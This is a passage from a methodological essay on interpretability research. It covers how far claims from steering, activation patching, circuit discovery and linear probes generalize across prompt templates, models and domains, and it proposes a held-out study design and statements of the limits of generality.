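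Steering is weaker evidence than patching about how the model normally works. A patch inserts activations that the model computed for another prompt, but the steered activation h + αv may be unlike anything the model computes on its own.

### An average over the tested prompts

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to work out what such experiments support. The lowest level is association, such as whether a pattern in the activations goes with the right answer. Probes address this. The next is intervention, such as whether changing the activations changes the answer. The highest is the counterfactual, such as whether a model that answered "Tokyo" on a particular prompt would have answered "Beijing" if one head's output had been different. Evidence at one level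 doesn't settle questions at the next.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful patch establishes that

E[P(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x)] ≠ E[P(y | x)].

Here x is a prompt, y is an output such as "Beijing", and S is the set of components that the researchers alter. The term do(h_S := h̃_S) means that they set the activations of S to chosen values h̃_S. E is the average over prompts drawn from a distribution p.

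A patch can have a positive average effect and still lower the probability of the right answer on many prompts. If it raises that probability by 0.3 on two thirds of the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the rest, the average effect is 0.1. And if every prompt in p has the same template, we can't tell from the result what would happen under another one.

An intervention therefore supports a different claim from a probe, but only for the same prompts. The probe shows that the answer can be decoded from the activations, while the patch shows that the activations influence the answer. Moving to the counterfactual level wouldn't widen the claim either, because a counterfactual concerns a single prompt. Joshi and colleagues treat generalization as the separate problem of transportability, which is determining when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another.

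They also warn against calling a patched component "the" mechanism, since other components may produce the same effect. They say steering identifies a "control handle" on a concept, but showing that the model has an internal variable for that concept takes further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of text. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. This count depends partly on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

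In the geography study, the researchers could add their direction to the activations for questions whose correct answer is "no" and check whether the model now answers "yes". But this would work well even if the direction only prepares the word "yes", so they would still need the template with the letters A and B.

### Seven directions with similar average effects

If a concept has one direction, vectors computed from differently worded prompts should point roughly the same way. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested this on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Braun used 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, and seven types of prompt that differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples and the answer itself. For each question set and prompt type, Braun computed a steering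 vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

Braun compared vectors from seven prompt types. For the same question set, the cosine similarity between two types' vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet the vectors from all seven types shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, and no type was consistently better than the others. The types also tended to do well on the same question sets. One reason for the low cosines is that Braun read the activations at the answer when the prompt included it, and otherwise just before the answer would begin. But even among the prompt types that included the answer, the cosine fell as low as 0.25.

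Very different vectors can have the same effect. For small changes, adding v changes the margin by about u · v, where each entry of u is the change in the margin per unit change in one activation. If u is (1, 0), then (1, 3) and (1, −3) both raise the margin by about 1, although the cosine between them is −0.8. Only a vector's component along u affects the margin, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, countless vectors have the same component. Successful steering with a vector therefore doesn't show that it is the only direction for a concept.

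Braun's results are evidence against a single direction that accounts for the whole steering effect in every case, though not against a common component that accounts for some of it. If the seven vectors shared one effective component and differed only in parts that have no effect, they should succeed and fail on the same questions. But the correlations across individual questions were mixed, and the vectors from prompts with five examples and no instruction or answer correlated negatively with many of the others. On roughly a third of all questions, steering moved the model away from the intended answer.

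Braun tested every vector under the same prompt format. The experiment therefore shows that the wording used to compute a vector changes its direction, but not how well the vectors would work if the test prompts were worded differently.

### When a vector carries the format

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which represent a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. For antonyms, they gave the model pairs such as "Hot → Cold" and "Big → Small", followed by "Clean → ?". They then broke the pattern by changing the first word of each pair, as in "House → Cold", and patched in each attention head's average output from intact prompts. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that did most to restore the right answer, "Dirty".

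They did this for seven relations between words, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. In all four models, which had up to 72 billion parameters, the function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

For comparison, they built concept vectors from heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. They then added both kinds of antonym vector to a prompt in which the model could give either the antonym of "salty" or its French translation. In the larger Llama model, these tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

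| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model start a multiple-choice answer. A direction in the geography study that only prepares the word "yes" has the same problem.

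The two kinds of vector came from largely different heads, with only 6 of the top 100 shared in this model. The concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but their effects were generally smaller, and they did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that domain-specific truth directions steer better than general ones. Researchers who choose the vector with the largest effect in one format may therefore get one that is specific to that format.

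The heads were more general than the vectors. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they found the same influential heads as before. The same heads can therefore matter in several formats even if their outputs point in a different direction in each.

A good average effect may not show which task a vector carries. Suppose researchers compute a vector from examples such as France and Paris, Japan and Tokyo, and Egypt and Cairo. They intend it to mean "capital of", but each of these cities is also the largest in its country. If the capital is the largest city in 80 of 100 test countries, a vector that means "largest city in" could score 80%. Two versions computed from separate halves of the examples could also be almost identical. To tell the two tasks apart, the researchers would have to test countries whose capital is not the largest city, such as Turkey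 and Australia, and count how often the model names each city.

### Do circuits persist under other wordings?

Researchers also use interventions to find whole circuits. They score each connection in the model by how much it contributes to an output, keep the highest-scoring ones, and test them by fixing all the other connections at the values they take on a contrasting prompt. A good circuit still reproduces most of the model's behaviour.

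In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compared circuits across sentence patterns in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as after "The book on the table". They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, which for two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

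On this task in GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to encourage a plural verb in another, and the model became more likely to choose a singular verb. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of sentence patterns is unlimited.

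That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. An unlimited number of templates could still use a small number of circuits, and in this example the patterns fell into just two groups. Zheng and Shi also point out that low overlap is ambiguous when several components can do the same job.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much more stable circuits in two larger models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters. One task was to rate how grammatical a sentence is on a scale from 1 to 5. In one comparison, 74.9% of the connections overlapped between the circuits for the original and reworded instructions. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of questions would. When the experiment also renamed the labels in the prompt,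 such as the one before the sentence to be rated, the overlap was 39–56% in one set of results.

The two papers may differ because one varied the sentences themselves and the other mainly varied the instruction around them. Their models also differ greatly in size. *Query Circuits* (2025) falls between the two. It compared circuits of about 500 connections for rephrasings of a prompt in which the model has to supply a name. All the circuits shared 66 connections, which suggests a common core with many parts that vary. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning can make a model use more consistent circuits, so the degree of consistency may also depend on how the model is prompted.

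### Effects that survive a change of wording

Zheng and Shi tested whether the heads behind contextual entrainment keep their effect on new wordings and relations. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 19 relations in four families: association (such as countries and capitals), attribute, part–whole and taxonomy. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads, out of 1,024, whose removal by zero ablation did most to restore the margin. They measured the effect by normalized recovery:

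R = (margin after ablation − margin with the distracting sentence) / (margin without the sentence − margin with it).

In the example with Beijing and Tokyo, raising the margin from 1 to 2.5 gives R = 1.5/3 = 0.5. An R of 1 means full recovery, and a higher value means the model favours the right answer more strongly than it did without the distracting sentence. Zheng and Shi's averages cover only cases in which the distraction works. They included 1,722 of 2,280 prompts, those on which the model originally preferred the right answer and the distraction lowered the margin by at least 0.5.

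Each relation had two wordings, such as "The capital of China is" and "The capital city of China is". The heads had these effects under the same wording and under the other one:

| Family | Same wording | Other wording | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 1.67 | 1.49 | 89% |
| Attribute | 1.86 | 1.61 | 87% |
| Part–whole | 0.80 | 0.69 | 86% |
| Taxonomy | 1.72 | 0.97 | 56% |

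The effect stayed positive in every family, so it doesn't depend entirely on the wording. But for taxonomy it fell by almost half, even though the wording of most of those relations only changed from phrases like "is a kind of" to "is classified as". We also can't infer much from two such similar wordings about what would happen with a multiple-choice question.

Values far above 1 suggest that zero ablation does more than undo the distraction. Zheng and Shi also tried a gentler test on 80 heads that they found by searching on a mixture of all the relations. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from the undistracted prompts, which gave a recovery of 0.60 on a sample of 100 prompts. Setting the same heads to zero gave an average recovery of 1.46 across the full set of prompts. The heads clearly matter, but the size of their effect depends on the type of intervention.

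The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism is that heads found for a relation in one family had an average recovery of about 0.84 on relations in other families, while randomly chosen heads had a slightly negative effect. Setting the 80 heads from the mixed search to zero did not impair the model's ability to complete ordinary facts. The right answer was among its top three choices 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% before.

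This is better evidence of a common mechanism than successful probes in the same settings would be. Researchers often train a new probe for each setting, and each probe may rely on a different feature that the model ignores. Zheng and Shi kept the same heads when they changed the relation, and those heads still influenced the answer. A chance correlation in one question set could not produce that result.

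The pattern recurred in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both, heads worked best on the relation for which Zheng and Shi had found them, less well on others in the same family, and least well on other families. In each model, 79 of the 80 heads from the mixed search also turned up in at least one search on a single relation. Chance could explain much of this overlap, since 19 random selections of 80 heads would include about 63 of them in Mistral and 70 in Qwen. The overlap with heads from searches on a single family is better evidence, because it averaged 41 heads in Mistral and 46 in Qwen, compared with 6 and 8 expected by chance.

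Zheng and Shi searched for heads separately in each model, so the replication supports weak universality, meaning that the models share a principle but each implements it with its own components. They compared the two wordings only in the Llama model, so it is unknown whether the effect would hold under a different wording in the other two.

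## How far may a claim go, and what study would support a wider one?

Many studies of activations use a single prompt template, which is a weakness only if the researchers claim more than results from that template can support. Some useful claims need only one setting, and background knowledge sometimes justifies extending a finding far beyond the tested cases.

### What one setting can establish

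One sound experiment is enough to show that a pattern exists. Bürger and colleagues, for example, needed only one Llama 3 model to show that a language model can have a truth direction that also works on negated statements. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that allows no exceptions, provided the result is precise enough to rule out chance errors on a few items.

The psychologist Douglas Mook defended narrow experiments in "In Defense of External Invalidity" (1983). External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. Mook argued that critics often fault experiments for not generalizing when the experimenters never meant them to. An experiment may instead test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

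Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys fits this description. The monkeys clung to a cloth figure that gave no milk rather than a wire figure that did. This counted against the theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them, even though monkeys in the wild never meet cloth or wire mothers. *Beyond External Validity* (Calder, Phillips and Tybout, 1983) likewise holds that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory.

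Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to add hours on a clock, a task that doesn't require a neural network. These networks don't represent any population of interest, but they can be used to test strong universality, which predicts that networks trained in the same way will learn the same features. Contrary to that prediction, the networks learned different features.

Mook adds that an artificial setting can make a generalization more convincing. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable, so the probes might have detected probability instead. To test this, Li and Kim trained probes on a deliberately unnatural sample, with grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the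 most probable fifth. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. This sample ruled out probability as the explanation more clearly than a representative one could have.

Mook's defence doesn't apply to the geography study. The study tested no theory that its result could have refuted, and the researchers called their finding universal, which is a claim about other settings. To support that claim, they would need to show that the laboratory result also holds in the field, which is another of the common replies to doubts about external validity that Mitchell (2012) lists. For a probe, this means testing it with other templates and questions. Without such tests, they would need a reason to expect the pattern in untested cases.

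### One sample of bismuth, many samples of wax

In *A System of Logic*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill asks why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general conclusion, while countless instances without a known exception sometimes do very little. For centuries, Europeans had seen only white swans, but they were wrong to conclude that all swans are white. They also believed that no men have heads below their shoulders, and were right, although the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported some. Mill points out that a bird's colour is more likely to vary than the position of a man's head, but says that explaining why this judgment is right requires a full theory of induction.

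He also says that we can trust a run of cases without exceptions only if we have reason to believe that we would have come across any exceptions that existed. Researchers who always use the same template don't meet this condition for other templates, because they would never see an exception that occurred under one of them.

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The two have the same form, but the first is so secure that chemistry books rely on a few measurements, while the second is weak. Norton attributes the difference to the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. "Wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which may melt at different temperatures.

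Norton concludes that no general rule tells us when we may infer "all" from "some". Each such inference depends on facts about its subject, and these facts can have exceptions of their own. Sulfur, for example, is an element with several forms that melt at different temperatures. According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, such a fact gives us a reason to believe that the sample represents the population within a fairly narrow margin of error, though further evidence can defeat that reason.

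Nelson Goodman showed that whether observations support a general claim also depends on the words used to state it. He defined something as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second claim implies that any emerald not examined before that date is blue. Goodman used the word "projectible" for predicates, such as "green", that we can reasonably extend to new cases.

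The geography study has the same problem. Its data fit the claim that the direction separates right answers from wrong ones in any prompt, but they fit equally well the claim that it does so only in prompts that ask for yes or no. The narrower claim is a more realistic concern than emeralds being grue, because probes that work only in certain prompts, like Devbunova's usual probe for tests, are common.

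The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that we can extend "green" but not "grue" to new cases because only "green" names a natural kind. Norton replies that nobody has a general account of natural kinds, and that scientists in practice take them from the central terms of their current theories. This helps little in interpretability, which has no established theory of whether "true" or "being evaluated" names a single kind of thing inside a language model.

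*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) criticizes Norton's view, arguing that the central disputes about induction concern the standards and aims we should adopt, and that material facts don't settle them. For probes, facts about training may give a reason to expect a pattern in a new model, but they can't determine whether an AUROC of 0.8 is good enough, or how many exceptions a claim about "language models" may have. Researchers have to choose those standards and state them.

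### Why induction heads should be widespread

Induction heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in a text. Finding them in some language models is a reason to expect them in others, because training rewards copying. A model's training loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. Suppose an unusual name has appeared once in a text, and its first word now appears again. A model that can't copy from earlier text might give the second word a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a loss of 9.2. If copying raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, so a model has many chances to reduce its loss this way.

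An induction head needs the output of a 1-back head in an earlier layer. We therefore have reason to expect induction heads in any transformer with at least two attention layers and enough training on ordinary text. They may be missing from a transformer with one layer, which cannot combine two heads in this way, and from a model trained only on text without repetition, where they would be of no use.

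This reasoning doesn't depend on a prompt template. Researchers can test for induction heads by giving a model a random series of tokens twice, with no instruction or topic. But the reasoning supports only a claim about what the heads do, not which layer they will be in. Trott found that the position of the simpler 1-back heads varied between retrainings of the same model.

Some concepts depend much more on the experimenter's wording, as the opposite trends from Noël's pairs of texts show. A model may have learned a general concept of being tested, since people write a lot about exams and experiments. But we can't infer from its training objective that it will treat Noël's twelve texts as examples of that concept, so results from one pair do not reliably predict results from another.

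Truth and grammaticality fall somewhere in between. Li and Kim discuss a hypothesis by Ravfogel and colleagues that models separate true statements from false ones because each kind tends to occur with its own kind in ordinary text. A model that tracks which kind it is reading can therefore predict the next statement better. If this is right, it gives a reason to expect some truth direction in any model trained on such text, but less reason to expect the same direction to work when the model is instructed to lie.

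Li and Kim don't know whether grammatical and ungrammatical sentences cluster in the same way. They point out that researchers could check this for Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data.

### What the geography study supports

Nobody has offered a comparable reason for the direction in the geography study, so its claims can't go much further than its data. The table gives the strongest sentence the data support for each of the five parts of the claim, along with a tempting sentence they don't support.

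| Place | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The separation appeared in all five models, which come from three families. | Most language models show this separation. |
| Templates | It appeared under a template that asks for yes or no and ends in "Answer:". | It appears however one asks the question. |
| Questions | It should appear for most new yes/no questions of the same kind about world geography. | It appears for questions on any subject. |
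| Layers | It appeared at the final token of the middle layer. | The middle layer is where models work out the answer. |
| Methods | The difference of means finds a direction that separates the two classes. | Models have one direction for the right answer, and any method would find it. |

The results support only the combined claim that, in five models from three families, the difference of means at the final token of the middle layer separates short geography questions with the answer "yes" from those with the answer "no" under one template.

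This sentence also does not call the direction "a representation of the right answer", because the direction may only separate an upcoming "yes" from an upcoming "no". Testing more models would not justify that description.

### A design with 192 prompts

To support a wider claim, the researchers could keep 24 questions but take six from each of four domains: geography, chemistry, arithmetic and the meanings of words. Each question would ask about a statement, such as "Lima is in Peru", with three true and three false statements in each domain. Each question would appear in eight templates, so each model would process 192 prompts.

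The templates should distinguish between explanations that the original study could not. Four templates require a "yes" or "no" answer, and four require the letter A or B, with the meaning of the letters assigned at random for each question. In each group, the question is whether the claim is true in two templates and whether it is false in the other two. Each example is labeled by whether the claim itself is true. A direction that only represents an upcoming "yes" would rank true claims above false ones in the yes/no templates that ask whether the claim is true, below them in those that ask whether it is false, and at random in the four letter templates.

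Eight templates by one author may resemble each other in ways the author doesn't notice. *Validating LLMs in social science (2026)* points out that comparing prompts finds only the best of a limited, arbitrary set that reflects the researcher's intuitions. A better study would take wordings from studies by different groups, or have eight people write one each. It would also fix the list before anyone sees a result.

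The researchers then hold out whole templates and whole domains. To test chemistry under the eighth template, for example, they compute the direction from the other three domains under the other seven templates. That gives 18 × 7 = 126 training prompts and six test prompts. Repeating this for all 32 combinations of template and domain tests each of the 192 prompts once. They can choose the layer using only the training prompts, and repeat the whole procedure with logistic regression to see whether the result depends on the method.

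A text classifier, trained and tested on the same prompts, provides the surface-form baseline. It should score about 0.5, because words about chemistry help little in classifying arithmetic prompts. A much higher score would mean that the wording of the prompts reveals the labels.

The study also needs a different selection of models. Testing one model from each of five families would take about as much work as testing five models from three families, but would count as five cases instead of three.

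The weak point of this design is that its 192 prompts contain only 24 different questions, which makes the score for a single template imprecise. Even if the directions were useless, a template's AUROC, averaged over the four domains, would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Using 24 questions per domain would roughly halve that standard deviation and require 768 prompts per model, which still takes little compute. If each template had its own questions instead, the researchers couldn't tell whether a low score came from the template or from its questions.

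### Which result would justify which wording

Two easier tests help to interpret the results. In one, the template is new but the domains are familiar, and in the other the domain is new but the templates are familiar. In both, the test questions themselves have to be absent from the training data. The combined results would justify these wordings:

| Result | Justified wording |
|---|---|
| True claims score higher when the right reply is "yes", lower when it is "no", and at random with letters | The direction separates an upcoming "yes" from an upcoming "no". |
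| High scores under new templates, about 0.5 on new domains | One direction works for these four subjects under varied wordings. |
| High scores on new domains, about 0.5 under new templates | Under these templates, the direction carries over to new subjects. |
| High scores when both are new, in every family | In these families, one direction separates true from false claims across subjects and templates like those tested. |
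| The same, except under one template | It does so under seven of the eight templates, with a description of the exception. |
| The text classifier does as well as the probe | The wording of the prompts predicts the labels. |

The second result would not show whether the model has a general representation of truth or the probe has added up four narrower directions. The last would support only the claim that the model's activations contain some information about the wording.

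A claim about "most templates" would be fair if the pattern appeared in all eight templates tested and the eight were a random sample. The bound for an unbroken run of successes would then put the share of templates with the pattern at 69% or more. With seven out of eight, the bound is 53%, which only just supports "most". Four domains out of four give a bound of 47%, and three model families out of three give 37%, so even a perfect result would not justify "most domains" or "most model families".

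### Reporting every template's score

Suppose the eight templates give AUROCs of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.58 and 0.31. The direction works very well under six templates, hardly at all under one, and backwards under another. The average of 0.82 could suggest that it works fairly well under all of them, so readers can see the differences only if the researchers report all eight scores.

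Social scientists have developed a systematic way to do this, called multiverse analysis. Researchers list the reasonable choices at each step of a study and run the analysis for every combination. A specification curve plots the results from smallest to largest, usually above a chart of the choices behind each one.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents (2026)* tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. It used 2,430 configurations, which varied the models, prompt framings, questions and other settings. In some configurations the models showed no anchoring or the reverse effect, while in others the effect was stronger than people usually show. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring or none at all, and defended the choice of configuration in either case.

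The direction of a result can hold widely even when its size depends on the prompt. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh studied six language models that answered three questions from a 2024 election survey in the role of American voters. The study used a space of 2,592 combinations of choices. The difference between the parties pointed in the same direction in 95% of cases for two questions and 83% for the third. On gun control, question framing accounted for about 16% of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5%. For the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

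Both studies concern what models write, and activations may be more or less sensitive to the same choices. But a study of probes could use the same method, varying the template, layer, token and training method.

Researchers disagree about how to read such a curve. *IPMAN (2026)* distinguishes a view that focuses on the estimates from one that focuses on the specifications, the combinations of choices that produced them. It mentions an analysis of political science with 3.6 billion specifications, which seemed to show that research in the field isn't robust. Most scholars favour the focus on specifications, according to *IPMAN*, but the usual plots don't support it well.

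The range from 0.31 to 0.97 across the eight templates is less informative than what the two worst templates have in common. If both ask whether the claim is false, the direction is probably related to the reply. If one is just badly written, researchers might reasonably exclude badly written templates from their claim, provided they say so.

### Counting the settings in which a pattern held

Some recent papers already test their findings in many settings and report how often they held. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) studies how models process multiple-choice questions. For each prompt and layer, it calculates how the activations at different token positions vary together and summarizes the result by its effective rank, roughly the number of separate patterns needed to describe it. Two equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 2. If one pattern carries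 90% of the variance and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

In 14 models from four families, on 12 benchmarks, the effective rank fell to a minimum somewhere between the first and last layers and then rose again. Eliasof then looked for the same profile in further settings:

| Setting | What the count combines | Pattern held in | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat templates | 2 models × 4 benchmarks | 8 of 8 | 2 |
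| Languages other than English | 2 versions of one model × 5 languages | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Professional subjects | 2 models × 3 subjects | 6 of 6 | 2 |
| Written responses | 20 combinations of model and task × 7 stages of the response | 140 of 140 | 3 |

The 140 cases come from only three models, so they count as only three cases when used as evidence about other models. Eliasof warns that they are not 140 independent model evaluations. If the cases were independent, we could estimate that at least 98% of such cases have the pattern.

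The criterion is also easy to meet. Each of the 140 cases counts if Eliasof can be confident that more than half of the responses reach their minimum somewhere other than the first or last layer and then rise. In a model with 28 layers, a minimum at a random layer would meet the first condition 93% of the time. Requiring a rise adds almost nothing, because when the minimum comes before the final layer, the final value is higher unless the two are tied.

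Other results in the paper are stronger evidence. In three models, shortening or lengthening the instructions, reordering the options and replacing some of them did not change which layer had the lowest effective rank. Before training, the effective rank of a small Pythia model was nearly the same at every depth, so the profile isn't due only to the architecture. These results support a claim about which layer has the lowest effective rank across several wordings of a multiple-choice question.

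The results don't support an equally wide claim about the later rise. Seven properties, most of them features of surface form such as prompt length and number of options, explain about 5% of the variance in the minimum's depth but 62% in the size of the rise. The choice of measure also matters, since the minimum was between the first and last layers for 99.97% of prompts with Eliasof's measure but for 85.7% with a similar one that omits a centring step. This comparison sampled only five depths, so chance would give 60%.

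The compressed layers were almost the same when the instruction was only to inspect the options as when it was to choose one. The compression may therefore be common to many kinds of prompt. If so, Eliasof's claim is too narrow in this respect, because it presents the pattern as a feature of how models select answers.

### When transfer depends on the model

Li and Kim's study is an example of how to report a result that differs between models. They trained difference-of-means probes on sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets, each covering a particular kind of grammatical error. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained with shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. The share of datasets on which probes succeeded ranged from 13.4% in the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% in the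 largest Qwen3 model.

Li and Kim trained probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. In two Llama models, these probes had only a slightly lower success rate than probes trained on other datasets in the same language, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B the rate was drastically lower. They conclude that the representation of grammaticality is general across languages in some models, which fits the result much better than a claim about all language models would.

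Even so, the claim has limits. Li and Kim tested transfer between languages only in the five models with the strongest results in English, so we can't tell how the other 20 would do. The threshold for success is also low. In languages other than English, successful probes were right only about 61% of the time when tested in the language they were trained on. Although the study covers many models and kinds of error, it used only one template, the bare sentence, and probed only the final layer.

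### Stating the limits of a claim

In 2017, the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of constraints on generality. Researchers use it to say which populations they expect their result to apply to, and why. The statement covers the people studied, the materials, the procedure and the historical or cultural context. Researchers also say whether they have reason to believe the result depends on other features of the study.

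For a study of probes, models take the place of people, and templates and questions are the materials. The layer, the token and the way of computing the direction belong to the procedure. A statement for the original geography study might read:

"We expect this separation in models of similar size from these three families, for short yes/no questions about world geography asked with the template we print in full. We have no evidence about other templates or subjects. We chose the middle layer in advance and have not tested other layers. The direction may separate the words 'yes' and 'no' rather than right and wrong answers."

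Stating a finding's scope makes later results easier to interpret. If another team finds no separation with new geography questions under the same template, that counts against the original finding. If the separation disappears when the answers are A and B, the original finding still stands but doesn't extend to letter answers.

A statement of limits can also become a formality. Researchers can put "universal" in the title and the constraints near the end, where few people will read them. They can also list every possible limitation without saying which ones they consider likely. Simons and colleagues ask for reasons partly to prevent this. In the geography study, the researchers would have to explain why they expect the result to hold in models they did not test, and five successes under one template would be a weak reason.
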